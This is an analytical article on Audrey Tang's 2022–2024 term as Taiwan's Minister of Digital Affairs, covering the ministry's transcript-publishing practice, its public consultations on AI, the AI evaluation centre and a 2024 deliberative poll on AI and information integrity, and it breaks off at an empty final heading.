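# Audrey Tang as Taiwan's first Minister of Digital Affairs, 2022–2024

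## What was the new ministry, and how openly did Tang run it?

Audrey Tang is a Taiwanese programmer who served as the country's first Minister of Digital Affairs, from 27 August 2022 to 20 May 2024. Tang left school at 14, spent decades in open-source software and came to politics through g0v, a decentralised community of volunteers who build civic tools outside the state. In 2014 Tang joined the protesters who occupied parliament. Tang entered the cabinet, the Executive Yuan, in 2016 as a minister without portfolio and coordinated digital projects for almost six years without heading a ministry. Two projects linked with Tang, vTaiwan and a map of face-mask stocks, became well known abroad. vTaiwan was an online consultation that fed into Taiwan's rules for Uber. g0v members started the map, and Tang enlarged it.

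The new ministry, which styles itself "moda", took over work from several older bodies. Tang listed them in a June 2022 interview on SayIt, an online archive of public speech that Tang helps maintain: the cabinet's cyber security department, parts of the National Communications Commission (the telecoms and broadcasting regulator), the data platforms of the National Development Council, and the economics ministry's work on software and platform businesses. The Taipei Times (2022) reported that Tang's two political deputies were Chiueh Her-ming, an engineering professor, and Lee Huai-jen, chairman of the company iPass. Below them were six departments, for digital strategy, resilient infrastructure, communications resources, digital government, international networks and data innovation, and two administrations, for digital industries and cyber security.

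Tang described the ministry's task on SayIt as a "trilemma of participation, progress, and safety", three aims the ministry would have to pursue together. For the first two years, the slides *建立全民數位韌性* ("Building digital resilience for all"), which Tang presented as minister, set the more concrete goal of establishing varied communications links that could survive a disaster or an attack and backing up the data services that government and society depend on. An early staff report, the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *本部各單位業務報告書面資料* (2022), allocated NT$550 million to the emergency networks over 2023 and 2024.

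In the June 2022 interview Tang also called moda "a regulator and licensor of none, but a promoter of many", which understated its powers. The ministry's founding statute put it in charge of managing communications resources. In February 2024, with Tang in office, it designated the operator Chunghwa Telecom to provide universal data service in particular villages, according to the ministry's minutes of a later meeting, *數位發展部第10次主管會議紀錄* (2025). Tang's description fits AI and personal data better. Taiwan had no single data protection authority; each ministry enforced privacy rules in its own field, and Tang did not want moda to take over. During Tang's term the National Science and Technology Council, the government's science agency, was in charge of drafting an AI Basic Act, so Tang's own AI work had to proceed mostly by testing, consultation and persuasion. Moda took up the draft only later,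 and was leading the work in April 2025, according to its *數位發展部第11次主管會議紀錄* (2025). Parliament passed the act on 23 December 2025 and made the council the competent authority, leaving moda to write a framework for classifying AI risks.

The ministry's founding was not very open. *Hopes and Concerns for Taiwan’s New Ministry of Digital Affairs*, an analysis published in The Diplomat just before the launch, drew on a joint statement by Taiwanese human rights and technology groups, who complained that information on the ministry's structure had come too late for them to comment on it. Tang planned to publish open-source code and let other agencies copy the example, but the article said it was unclear whether the ministry would have the authority to make them do so.

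### The rules for visitors

Tang also led by example on open government. Tang uses the term "radical transparency" for recording meetings and publishing the recordings or transcripts. In an undated remark on SayIt, apparently from before the ministry existed, Tang said, "in a meeting I'm a chair of, I publish everything." This included material from the drafting stage of a policy, which Taiwan's freedom of information law normally keeps confidential but allows officials to release for the public good. Tang called this disclosure a working condition.

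The Ministry of Digital Affairs (moda) put the practice into a written procedure, the *數位發展部唐鳳部長訪賓拜會處理原則*, or principles for handling visits to Minister Tang. The principles cover companies and business groups, journalists who come for interviews, and anyone else who comes to discuss the work of the ministry or its agencies. They exempt official and courtesy visits by elected politicians, civil servants, people doing public work on behalf of a government body, guests of the foreign ministry, and staff of foreign missions in Taiwan.

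Before a meeting with anyone else, staff tell the visitors that they will record it and release the result to the public. If a visitor refuses, the minister declines the meeting or ends it. Someone from the minister's office sits in, and staff record the whole conversation in audio or video. They may also transcribe all or part of it. The ministry must then publish at least one of these records. It may release a transcript after giving those present ten days to correct it, or after deleting anything the law requires it to keep secret. The ministry releases recordings under the CC BY 4.0 licence, which lets anyone reuse them with credit. It releases transcripts under CC0, a waiver of all rights, so anyone can copy and translate them without asking.

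The last clause, on favours, covers requests that a visitor makes outside the legal procedure. If granting one might break a law, a business rule or a contract, staff must record it on a cabinet form and send the form to the ministry's ethics office. If a visitor makes a planned attempt to influence a decision, the Lobbying Act requires the minister to refuse or register it. The transcript is published in addition to these older registers.

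The procedure was fairly loose. It applied to Tang's visitors but not to those of the deputy ministers, allowed a partial transcript alongside the recording, and set no deadline for publication. A footnote describes the text as a working document based on past experience, open to revision and without the force of a regulation. The principles therefore gave reporters no legal right to the record of a missing conversation.

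### The monthly meetings

Moda also published transcripts of its regular meetings between the minister and the heads of departments and agencies. The first was on 29 September 2022 and the eighteenth on 28 March 2024, so the ministry held roughly one a month.

In SayIt's *數位發展部第一次部務會議* (2022), the transcript of the ministry's first meeting, staff discuss which questions and answers the ministry should post. One view was that a question should be posted if it had attracted public attention. Lee Huai-jen explained that the first batch consisted of matters legislators had asked about and the media had reported. Someone warned that legislators would ask why their own questions were missing. According to another passage on SayIt, very specific requests for material from legislators should stay off the site for now, because outsiders and the legislators themselves might misread them. Tang asked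 what would happen if three or four people made the same request, and was told that it would then be posted.

This small exchange is typical of what such transcripts preserve. The transcript shows officials weighing openness against the risk of annoying members of parliament, and the minister pushing for release. The finished web page would show only which questions were published. In another exchange on SayIt, staff talked about publishing the ministry's internal guidelines and program code in full by the end of the year.

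On the same day, Wu Ying-chun of the ministry's information office presented a plan for running the website, *數位發展部官網維運作業流程規劃報告* (吳, 2022). It required approval from the second tier of management for ordinary items and from the top tier for sensitive ones. Press releases would pass through the spokesperson's office twice, once as a draft and once for final authorisation. The plan also provided for a backup on IPFS, a network that stores files across many computers, with every earlier version kept. This matters for trust in the record because the old version of a page would remain if the ministry later altered it.

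### One conversation, from meeting to record

One example of the practice is a call with OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. The visitor principles covered company meetings of this kind, and the ministry published the conversation on its website, speaker by speaker. *Conversation with OpenAI* is undated, but Tang refers in it to a survey held around that year's Summit for Democracy and to consultations planned for June and July, which suggests the call took place in spring 2023. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, and his colleague Arka Dhar asked the questions. Tang's speechwriter, John Scott Marchant, also attended.

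Nobody seems to have edited the transcript much. It gives the name of one software tool correctly in one place and as "talk to CD" in another, and it renders k-means clustering, a standard statistical method, as "Cayman's cluster". After Tang's connection failed during an attempt to share a screen, the transcript continues with small talk about where in London Dhar lived. It doesn't include the screens, which Tang had wanted to show because the point was "impossible to explain in words".

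Zaremba asked how far a wider public could settle questions of AI policy, and what Taiwan had learned from Polis, an online survey tool that groups participants by how they vote on one another's statements and shows which statements find support across the groups. Tang said the organisers of the 2015 consultation on Uber had begun with nine statements. Three let participants say who they were, for instance that they drove for a living. Three came from the ministers of transport, finance and economic affairs, who disagreed among themselves, and three summed up the positions of the taxi union, Uber and the rural cooperatives that ran similar services. The organisers wanted people who felt outnumbered to find themselves represented from the start. Tang advised running a survey for three weeks, since the first week tends to produce statements so general that hardly anyone disagrees, and useful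 detail comes later. Tang also advised the host to promise beforehand to answer whichever statements had the widest support.

Zaremba then asked for a list of cases in which the process had worked and cases in which it had not. "Well, this process always works," Tang replied. Tang said that a consultation always yields some consensus, but that the people affected may not accept it as legitimate. Opponents can argue that the question belongs to the courts, or that one political party is staging a show. If the host promises to answer and then doesn't, the exercise becomes a survey "for show". These warnings are useful, but Tang did not give the list or name a single consultation that had failed. A press release about the meeting would very probably have left out both the question and the fact that Tang didn't fully answer it.

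In the transcript, Tang also said that Taiwan had 20 national languages and that GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, could handle only Mandarin. Using it in public consultations would therefore worsen the existing injustice to speakers of the other 19. Dhar replied that OpenAI had done additional training to help preserve Icelandic and could look into something similar, and Tang offered to introduce the company to people working to preserve Taiwanese. Anyone could read this exchange, including an admission that a ministry courting a technology company might prefer to keep private.

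The transcript preserves Tang's claims with nothing to help a reader judge them. For example, Tang remarked in passing that vTaiwan alone had "passed half a dozen laws, and regulations", and neither guest questioned it, although a consultation can at most shape what parliament or a ministry adopts. The transcript also does not show what became of the language offer, but the ministry's index of published records lists a second conversation with OpenAI on 19 March 2024, so the contact continued.

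### How much was "everything"?

Tang's old claim to publish everything does not hold for the ministry as a whole, because the visitor principles exempt many of the people with whom a minister settles policy: members of parliament, other ministers and their staff, and foreign diplomats. A legislator could lobby for a company without producing a transcript, but the company's own manager could not. The exemptions have ordinary reasons, since a foreign envoy may be unable to speak on the record and a minister cannot force another branch of government to accept the terms. But because of them, the procedure opened up the ministry's dealings with business, the press and private groups far more than its dealings with the rest of the state.

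Tang's wording later became more careful. In an undated remark on SayIt, Tang spoke of publishing the monthly ministry meetings, interviews and "important conversations" with industry. This was a narrower promise, and it leaves someone to decide which conversations are important. Tang said the purpose was to share the "how and why" of policymaking and not just the decisions, so that civil society would have the same context as officials. Without the published records, journalists would need an interview or a leak to learn the Uber details above or hear about the argument over legislators' requests.

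The practice also made business requests visible. When Tang visited Taiwan's fintech association in November 2022, a speaker raised the problem that virtual-asset trading platforms have little physical plant or equipment, apparently an obstacle under existing law. In SayIt's *唐鳳部長拜訪臺灣金融科技協會逐字稿* (2022), Tang replies that the proposal would certainly be positive for the information businesses under moda and that the main task was to reach agreement with other ministries. A bank regulator, a consumer group or a competing firm could learn from the transcript what the industry wanted and how the minister viewed it. It is harder to establish whether publication also discouraged improper requests, since a lobbyist who stayed away because of the recording would not appear in the archive.

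Some visitors could use the published transcripts to their advantage. When an association of IT managers visited on 2 June 2023, according to SayIt's *中華民國資訊經理人協會拜會唐鳳部長逐字稿* (2023), a speaker noted that the transcript would go online and so amounted to a kind of announcement. Tang agreed that a link to the ministry's own domain carried a certain credibility, and someone said it was nearly as good as a press release. Guests who see the transcript this way are likely to prepare what they say.

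The main objection to publishing transcripts is that people speak less freely when they know the public will read what they say. The evidence for this here is suggestive but thin. At a meeting with the American Chamber of Commerce on 12 December 2023, Lee suggested that the guests put one subject to the labour ministry first, "because this topic is going to the papers", and then proposed a different panel (SayIt, *Lee Huai-jen*, a page of the deputy's published remarks). Lee may have been avoiding the record, or just redirecting a question that belonged to another ministry. At the monthly meeting in February 2024, an official proposed a step so that nobody would wrongly conclude that work on data law had stalled (SayIt, *數位發展部第十七次部務會議逐字稿*, 2024). Officials worry about appearances behind closed doors too, so this hardly proves that the transcript changed what they said. The OpenAI call is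 evidence against the objection, because Tang criticised the guests' product directly to them and on the record.

The complaint that the ministry published too much is better supported. The Ministry of Digital Affairs' *新聞參考資料*, its index of published records, has fifteen entries for the eight weeks from 29 February to 24 April 2024. They include the monthly meeting, press conferences, magazine columns, a podcast, and conversations with a Yale delegation and a group of Stanford students. The index gives each entry's date and title but doesn't show which ones contain a decision, so someone who wanted to know what the ministry had done about a particular problem would have to read through hours of talk. Publishing this much did not prevent later complaints that the public did not know what the ministry did.

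### After Tang

As soon as Tang left, the ministry replaced the transcripts of its monthly meeting with summary minutes. Huang Yen-nun, the next minister, chaired his first meeting on 5 June 2024, sixteen days after taking over. The ministry renamed the meeting, restarted the numbering at one, and issued a three-page "public version" of the minutes. The Ministry of Digital Affairs' *數位發展部第1次主管會議紀錄* (2024) lists those present, the items and the decisions, but not who argued for or against them. It records that the meeting approved changes to the rules on radio frequencies, and that Huang had fixed a new short form of the ministry's Chinese name and set three priorities: fighting fraud, strengthening digital resilience and developing the digital economy.

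Later minutes disclose less of the discussion and contain more paperwork. In the March 2025 minutes, 17 of the 21 pages are written reports from the departments and agencies, full of dates, budgets and case numbers. The ministry had published similar reports in 2022, but alongside the transcript. The 2025 minutes have only the word "omitted" under the headings for discussion items and motions from the floor. By January 2026, under Huang's successor Lin Yi-jing, the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *數位發展部第20次主管會議紀錄* (2026) also left out the minister's closing instructions. The minutes of 21 May 2026, in the ministry's *數位發展部第24次主管會議紀錄* (2026), are still written as items and decisions.

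Three pages of minutes are quicker to use than a transcript for someone who wants to know what the ministry decided, but they do not show how it reached the decision, which is what Tang had set out to publish. Tang's successors had no obligation to continue the practice. The visitor principles bore Tang's name in their title and had no legal force, and Tang had run the practice as a personal condition of work. In 2022 The Diplomat had asked whether a ministry that led by example could create lasting rules. The ministry dropped Tang's publication practice within three weeks of Tang's departure.

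## How did Tang want AI to be governed, and what did the ministry start?

Tang's transcripts let the public watch officials at work. Tang also wanted ordinary citizens to help decide which AI risks matter most and whose values AI systems follow, and in 2023 the ministry began trying out ways to ask them.

Tang calls the wider idea plurality, meaning technology that helps people who differ to cooperate without erasing their differences. The name is partly a pun, because the Mandarin word for "digital", 數位, can also suggest "plural", and Tang liked the title "plural minister". While in office, Tang worked with the economist Glen Weyl on *Plurality*, a copyright-free book about the idea that came out in 2024. In the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Conversation with Committee on Generative AI*, a transcript from late 2023, Tang says the book explores how language models could enrich public consultation,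 since voting conveys little of what people think.

### Why ask the public?

Tang's case starts from how little information people can give the government through a referendum. Drivers in a rural cooperative, for example, may have worked out a fair way to share rights and keep everyone insured, but in a referendum they can only vote yes or no. Tang called this a problem of insufficient "bitrate".

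Tang made a similar point about risk in the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Interview with OpenAI Researcher Husan Chahal*, apparently from autumn 2023. Tang said governments find the social risks of AI "difficult, if not impossible" to measure, and that Taiwan had already faced this problem with pollution. Officials see the environment differently from the people who suffer the damage, so the state had begun taking sensor readings from schoolchildren, teachers and activists. A danger that looks minor to the government can be a matter of life and death for one unprepared group. Tang wanted people to be able to report harm from AI quickly and in the same way.

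If that is right, public participation is itself a safety measure, and Tang has some grounds for saying that participation, progress and safety need not compete. "We don't make trade-offs for emerging technologies," Tang told a London School of Economics webinar on 1 December 2023, according to Thian's *‘Turning conflicts into co-creation’*. The ministry would look for ways to serve both safety and progress.

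Tang also thought AI should be "assistive intelligence" that helps people work things out together. Tang's usual example was Talk to the City, software that uses a language model to sort transcripts into clusters of similar opinions. Tang said at the webinar that no human brain can process 1,000 different positions, but a person can read a map of them, and participants can correct the software where it gets their views wrong. Tang's own assistant was a model that ran on a laptop and had learned from Tang's published transcripts. It helped draft emails without sending data to an outside company.

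Tang told TIME (2023) that the people themselves should decide how AI behaves, and not "just a few engineers in the top labs". Tang used the term epistemic injustice for the harm done when mainstream AI ignores a community's norms or knowledge. Tang thought a community in that position should be able to reach its own rough consensus and have developers retrain or adapt the model to fit.

The claim about trade-offs is hard to sustain for the most capable models. Tang supported what Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, called "buffering". If a test showed that a new model had one-sixth of the capability needed for some serious harm, Tang argued that the developer should wait to release it, either for download or as a public online service, until society had strengthened its defences, because malicious actors might already have the rest. This gives up some access and progress for safety,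 at least for a time.

Tang also campaigned for openness. The Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Minister Audrey Tang attends London Tech Week AI Summit and Roundtable Meeting* (2023) describes a "Taiwan Model" that Tang presented in London in June 2023, with open models and democratic alignment as its two pillars. In another conversation that the ministry published, Tang reported signing a statement on openness with Mozilla and others, and said it would be a mistake to think that only proprietary systems are safe. Someone can hold both positions by favouring openness for models that are not too dangerous, but somebody then has to decide which models qualify. "No trade-offs" works better as advice to look for solutions that serve all three aims than as a description of every decision.

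### The extinction statement

Tang signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* of May 2023, a single sentence calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority on the level of pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed it.

In an undated remark on SayIt, Tang said the statement compared "the abuses of AI" with pandemics and nuclear proliferation, and Tang ranked climate change above all three. "Abuses" suggests people misusing AI, but the statement covers extinction by any route, including a system that escapes human control. Tang did not dismiss that possibility, telling Chahal that people at the ministry openly discussed the "probability of doom" and that nothing in the current design of AI would stop its general intelligence from growing. But the risks Tang thought the government could respond to within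 a day were narrow ones caused by a lack of preparedness, "not due to agentic super intelligence".

Tang called the statement an "umbrella" that had brought people together without setting out any specific action. In another remark on SayIt, Tang was proud to have signed it and added that reducing the risk was a job for the people, not for "a handful of experts". This democratic part was Tang's addition, since the statement includes nothing about who should reduce the risk.

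Some researchers and public figures had also called for a pause in AI development. Tang attributed these calls to anger at a gap in investment, with 30 researchers working on capability for every one working on safety. Tang did not call for a pause in the interview, but proposed investing as much in safety as in capability. Companies could then keep racing, but to be the first to align a powerful system rather than the first to build one. Tang took this "race to safety" to a summit in Washington in September 2023, according to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Minister Audrey Tang Attends Global Emerging Technology Summit* (2023).

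### How Polis looks for agreement

Tang's favourite tool for finding consensus was Polis, the survey software used in the Uber consultation. Participants see one short statement at a time and vote agree, disagree or pass. They can add statements for others to vote on, but they can't reply to anyone, which gives them little chance to quarrel.

The votes form a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement. Polis uses principal component analysis, a statistical method that compresses many columns into a few, to draw a map on which people who vote alike appear close together. It then divides the people on the map into groups, using only their votes and no data on party, age or job.

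Tang told the committee on generative AI that participants write all the statements, but the host can supply some. Tang had told OpenAI that the organisers of the Uber survey started it with nine statements. Hosts therefore have some influence over which issues divide people.

Polis can then rank the statements by their support across groups. For each group, it adds one to the number of agree votes and divides by the group's total votes plus two. It multiplies the results for all the groups:

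score = (agree₁ + 1)/(votes₁ + 2) × (agree₂ + 1)/(votes₂ + 2) × …

The extra one and two keep a handful of votes from counting as near-certainty. If a group casts only one vote, in favour, it contributes 2/3 instead of 1. To see what the multiplication does, suppose Polis has found one group of 80 people and one of 20, and everyone votes on two statements.

| Statement | Agree in group of 80 | Agree in group of 20 | Raw support | Cross-group score |
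|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 78 | 2 | 80% | 79/82 × 3/22 ≈ 0.13 |
| Y | 56 | 14 | 70% | 57/82 × 15/22 ≈ 0.47 |

X wins an ordinary count, but Y wins easily on the cross-group score because the small group's rejection of X lowers the product. The group of 20 counts as much as the group of 80. This protects minorities, but it also lets a small group block something most people want, and it favours statements that nobody strongly opposes.

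The ministry's own survey on generative AI, on its site polis.tw, had some of that problem. By 1 August 2023, 403 people had cast 8,591 votes, about 21 each, according to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Democratizing AI Futures Deliberative Workshops*. Polis sorted 260 of them into three groups: one more optimistic about AI, one fairly neutral, and one more concerned with human interaction. One statement with support across all three groups advised people to use AI with a positive attitude and learn to use it well together, and 94% of voters agreed with it. It is hard to see what a government could do with that. More usefully, 95% wanted labels for the sources behind AI-generated content, and 92% wanted civil servants trained before they used AI at work.

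### The "four" assemblies

On 25 May 2023 moda became an official partner of the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a non-governmental organisation. Divya Siddarth, formerly of Microsoft, and Saffron Huang, formerly of Google DeepMind, had launched CIP in August 2022. Its Alignment Assemblies project consults the public on how AI should develop. The project's other partners included OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the Ministry of Digital Affairs (2023). The ministry hoped to find where the public agreed on Taiwan's needs and risks, and to pass what it learned to policymakers and developers while the cabinet worked on an AI Basic Act.

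Late that year Tang told the committee on generative AI, "We have hosted four assemblies". The ministry had run only one of them, the pair of workshops in Taiwan.

| 2023 | What happened | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|
| March | Polis survey and discussion of GPT models around the Summit for Democracy | CIP and Tang |
| June | Survey of 1,000 people in the United States, then an online forum | CIP and OpenAI |
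| August–September | Workshops in Taipei and Tainan | moda, with National Chengchi University |
| October | Public input on written principles for training a chatbot | CIP and Anthropic |

Tang led the March session, two months before the formal partnership. Tang said that the survey found more agreement than disagreement, even though people on Twitter were fighting over whether to speed AI up or rein it in, and that everyone recognised deepfakes and election disinformation as near-term risks. Tang and the other organisers took the findings to the leading AI companies and urged them to hold more detailed discussions.

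The companies then ran their own projects. In June the participants ranked competing values, such as honesty against harmlessness, and their answers helped set the agenda for the forum. In October Anthropic trained a model on principles that members of the public had helped to write. By Tang's account it was as capable as the company's standard version and did better on fairness. Tang contributed by encouraging and publicising this kind of work, but the results don't show what the Taiwanese public wanted.

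### The workshops in Taipei and Tainan

The ministry commissioned a centre at National Chengchi University to run its workshops, held in Taipei on 26 August and in Tainan on 2 September 2023. Each day opened with a short play. In one scene an office worker enters an AI-made picture in a photo competition and a judge spots it; in another a schoolboy's face-swapping program ends up producing a humiliating image of him. Participants then sat at six tables, one for each theme: the government's own use of AI, supervision and law, telling true information from false, open data, intellectual property, and the effects on education and thinking. The organisers had chosen the themes from research, news and the Polis survey. Each table was meant to have six members of relevant communities, two experts and two facilitators. Participants listed the benefits and problems in the morning and looked for policies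 in the afternoon.

The participants recommended regular public hearings, clear rules, courses in AI literacy, and review committees inside companies. They wanted AI-generated material to be traceable to its source, and one session strongly favoured compulsory marks on it. They also asked whether the time AI saves would go to workers or employers. The two sessions disagreed on whether competitions should judge AI-assisted work separately. Participants in Taipei focused more on ethics, and those in Tainan on practical uses and whether the law could keep up, according to National Chengchi University's *International College of Innovation Participates in ‘Democratizing AI Futures’ Social Dialogue* (2023).

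Only 95 people took part, and they were not representative of the population. About 40% were between 18 and 29, and over 60% worked in digital technology or design. According to the organisers, most were volunteers who had contributed to the Ideathon, the ministry's public contest for ideas, and the rest were invited experts. This suited one of the ministry's aims, which was to use part of the discussion to revise the entry rules for the next Ideathon. The debate about AI in competitions therefore had an immediate use, unlike most of the recommendations.

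The organisers also doubted whether a general public discussion suited the subject. They wrote that many participants knew little about the practical limits of AI, and that deeper analysis would take people with training or direct experience. This weakens Tang's argument but does not refute it. Tang valued citizens' knowledge of how AI affects their own lives, but the workshops assigned volunteers to topics at random, so a designer might spend the day on civil service procedure.

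Tang promised that the two workshops would help to adjust a Taiwanese language model, according to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Moda Holds Deliberative Workshops to Discuss Development and Ethical Issues*. In 2024 Tang said they had produced a "constitutional" document, a set of written principles, for training TAIDE, the model that the government's science agency was developing. The document is the most concrete result anyone has claimed for the workshops. Anyone could already download a pilot version of TAIDE, but Tang did not say which of its answers changed as a result of the workshops. Most of the recommendations were about laws, schools and industry, so somebody would have had to turn them into rules for a chatbot.

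### Does consultation change anything?

Critics of public consultation often object that, without binding force, it lends a government legitimacy and changes little. What the workshop organisers wrote partly supports this objection. They wrote that the participants "represent the people" and could serve as a "legitimate foundation" for national governance, but also that they could not determine or guarantee any effect on policy, which was up to the civil service. A group of 95, mostly volunteers, cannot carry the authority the organisers claimed for it, and the ministry had not committed to doing what the participants asked.

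Tang in effect replied with the Uber case. Tang told the committee on generative AI that the consensus among drivers, passengers and the company gave the government the legitimacy to hold Uber to account, and that Uber ended up working within a taxi fleet while keeping flexible prices. Tang also pointed to Join, the government's participation website, where a petition with 5,000 signatures went directly to a minister. The government responded within 60 days on average. On this view, a consultation does not have to be binding as long as officials have to answer it in public.

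That reply is reasonable for the Uber case, where the government had a dispute before it and ministers had the power to settle it. But the AI workshops had six broad themes and no pending decision. The ministry's next attempt, an online assembly in March 2024, had a narrower subject and invited people through text messages sent at random.

After leaving office, Tang went further, saying on SayIt that the ministry now holds an assembly for every category of AI risk, and that people harmed by such systems help draw up the "social licence" under which the systems may enter Taiwan. This would answer much of the objection, but Tang gave no example of a system that an assembly had kept out or forced to change.

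### The evaluation centre

The ministry's other main AI project was the AI Product and System Evaluation Center (AIEC), which opened on 6 December 2023 to test the models themselves. In a remark on SayIt, Tang compared the situation to crossing a frozen river without knowing where the ice is weak.

The centre started with language models. Its tests covered ten areas: safety, explainability, resilience, fairness, accuracy, transparency, accountability, reliability, privacy and security, according to Taipei Tech's *2023 Ministry of Digital Affairs launches AI product and system evaluation center* (2023). According to another passage on SayIt, Tang thought that no counterpart abroad tested for a broader range of risks. The US government's risk framework, which the centre followed closely, already covered these areas, though it was not itself a testing centre. Tang was especially keen to test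 how models make things up and treat communities unjustly.

Developers took part voluntarily. In March 2024 the ministry's digital industries administration issued draft test standards as "reference guidelines" (數位產業署, *人工智慧(AI)產品與系統評測參考指引(草案)*, 2024). Tang told developers that the centre could test freely downloadable models without asking them but would prefer an agreement, so that it could check new versions before release (SayIt). On 17 April 2024 the ministry proposed this to Meta, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Ministry of Digital Affairs reported that all four responded positively and that Meta and OpenAI gave preliminary agreement to submit models.

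The centre continued to grow after Tang's term, but its best-known work changed. By July 2026 it had assessed 163 language models on their grasp of traditional Chinese, understanding of Taiwanese society and fit with Taiwan's values, according to 中央社's *林宜敬：AIEC以台灣觀點評測模型 主權AI可創造商機* (2026). The ministry presented these assessments as part of "sovereign AI", meaning models that reflect a country's own perspective and run under its laws. Taiwan News reported that the minister, Lin Yi-jing, hoped Taiwanese companies could sell such systems abroad and said the centre would go on to test specialised models for fields such as law and finance.

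On 2 September 2026 the ministry published a ranking of 188 models. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol came first, followed by Anthropic's Claude-Fable-5 and Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro (吳, 2026, *數發部台灣主權AI評測出爐 本土模型「雅婷智慧」奪第4*). A model from the Taiwanese company Yating came fourth. It has 30 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, while Lin said that each of the top three had more than a trillion. A high rank shows that a model knows Taiwan well, but not that it is safe or keeps data private.

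The tests addressed Tang's concern that foreign models fit Taiwan badly, but more narrowly. Tang had said the centre would work with the country's many national languages. The 2026 language test used Chinese questions from the university entrance exam, which can't show how well a model handles Hakka or an Indigenous language. To test values, Lin said, the centre used questions on which Taiwan's governing and opposition parties agree with each other but not with China. One concerned the press, which is supposed to watch the government in Taiwan and speak for it in China. Such questions can identify a model that has absorbed Beijing's views. They leave out the issues that divide Taiwanese people, which were the ones Tang had wanted to put to the public.

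## What did the 2024 citizens' assembly on AI find, and did it change the law?

In March 2024 the ministry asked the public a more contested question, whether online platforms or the state should deal with the false and misleading material that people make with AI. It used a deliberative poll, in which a recruited sample answers the same survey before and after reading briefing papers, talking in small groups and questioning experts. Researchers use this method to learn what people would think if they had spent time on the subject, whereas an ordinary poll records their first reactions.

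The poll was about information integrity, meaning the accuracy and traceability of online information. The ministry commissioned National Yang Ming Chiao Tung University to run it, and the university used software from Stanford, as the Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Taiwan Deliberation on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity* describes.

### From 200,000 text messages to 44 groups

The invitations came from 111, the short number Taiwan's government uses for official text messages. A few days before the event, Tang told a visiting American delegation that people can remember one official sender and treat any other message claiming to come from the government as a scam (Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Conversation with Global Taiwan Institute*). Texting random numbers could also reach people who would never have volunteered for one of the 2023 workshops.

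The ministry sent 200,000 texts and got 1,760 valid replies, or 0.9%. The organisers chose a sample from these respondents that matched the population by gender, age and place of residence. *Deliberative Polling on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity* (Liu, 2024) reports that 447 people attended both sessions on the afternoon of 23 March, in 44 groups, and that 436 of them completed both surveys. Twelve of the groups consisted of digital workers. The organisers had planned to recruit about 50 digital workers through companies, news media and social networks, so the sample was not entirely random.

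The Ministry of Digital Affairs' *「Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity」Citizens’ Deliberative Assembly* describes how the assembly worked. Seven scholars advised on a briefing booklet with arguments for and against each proposal. Participants watched two short videos and then talked in groups of about ten. Stanford's software timed the speakers, set their order, encouraged quiet members and produced a live transcript. Tang later called the software "basically a glorified chess clock" (SayIt). Each group chose two questions for a panel of experts, who answered them in front of everyone.

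The assembly covered four topics. One was whether large platforms should regulate themselves or face stronger government supervision. The other three were how platforms should use AI to analyse new threats, help users, and raise standards. The organisers wrote the policy options beforehand. Participants scored each option from 0 to 10, and the organisers counted 6 or more as support.

### What people thought before and after

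The ministry published the final percentages and the changes, from which the earlier figures follow.

| Statement | Before | After | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platforms should bear primary responsibility | 88.5% | 85.3% | −3.2 |
| Government should bear primary responsibility | 87.2% | 86.2% | −1.0 |
| Government should impose large fines on platforms whose misuse of AI harms information integrity | 89.9% | 85.5% | −4.4 |
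| Government should have offending AI systems suspended until reviewed | 90.4% | 83.5% | −6.9 |
| Platforms should make users label AI-made material | 92.2% | 89.7% | −2.5 |
| Platforms should suspend users who seriously break the standards | 91.8% | 86.9% | −4.9 |
| Platforms must disclose their algorithms | 83.1% | 55.6% | −27.5 |
| Trust in moda | 59.0% | 68.2% | +9.2 |

Support for strict measures mostly fell but stayed high. One exception was support for requiring platforms to use new technology to detect AI-made content, which rose 2.6 points to 89%. Some of the caution may reflect the groups' questions about how Taiwan could enforce fines against foreign companies, whether a fine would exceed the profit from breaking the rules, and how officials could judge the truth of content without suppressing speech.

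The most interesting result is the fall in support for compulsory disclosure of algorithms, from five people in six to little more than half after an afternoon's discussion. A survey without deliberation would have shown only the higher figure. The ministry did not explain the fall.

The poll did not settle who should bear primary responsibility. It asked about platforms and the government separately, and about 85% gave "primary responsibility" to the platforms while about 86% gave it to the government, so most participants must have agreed with both statements. The ministry reported in its summary only that 85% wanted platforms to regulate themselves more and take primary responsibility, and Liu's case study repeats the point about self-regulation. A reader of either account could easily conclude that the public had chosen self-regulation.

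By the end of the assembly, the share of participants who saw AI as having a positive effect on their daily lives had risen by 9.3 points to 76.5%, and the share who saw a negative effect had more than doubled, to 34.9%. The average score on the knowledge quiz rose by about half a question, from 3.48 to 3.97.

### How far the results reach

The participants were unusual. More than 99% of the phone numbers texted produced no valid reply, and those who replied were willing to spend a Saturday afternoon at a government assembly. About 88% of participants had a college education or more. The organisers had wanted 53.6% to use a computer or the internet at work, to match the workforce, but 92.7% did. They weighted the results by gender, age and region, which would not correct for the imbalance in education or computer use. Tang later described the group as statistically representative by gender,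 location and occupation, but the ministry's figures contradict the claim about occupation.

Nobody from Kinmen or Matsu, Taiwan's islands near the Chinese coast, took part. This matters less than the skew in education, because a perfectly representative sample of 436 people would have included only about three from those islands.

The ministry reported no control group of people who answered both surveys without deliberating. Some of the change could therefore come from answering the same questions twice, and support that starts at 90% has more room to fall than to rise. Even in a truly random sample of this size, a figure of 85% would have a margin of error of about three points either way, which could explain the small changes but not the 27.5-point fall.

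The rise in trust is the weakest result. Participants rated the event 8 out of 10 on average, and people who enjoyed an event may well think better of its sponsor. Trust in scholars rose by about as much as trust in moda, which suggests that the event left participants with general goodwill. Still, the poll is much better evidence than the 2023 workshops. It supports the modest claim that educated, digitally active people who had heard the arguments still overwhelmingly wanted AI labels, penalties and some government supervision.

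### What the companies agreed to

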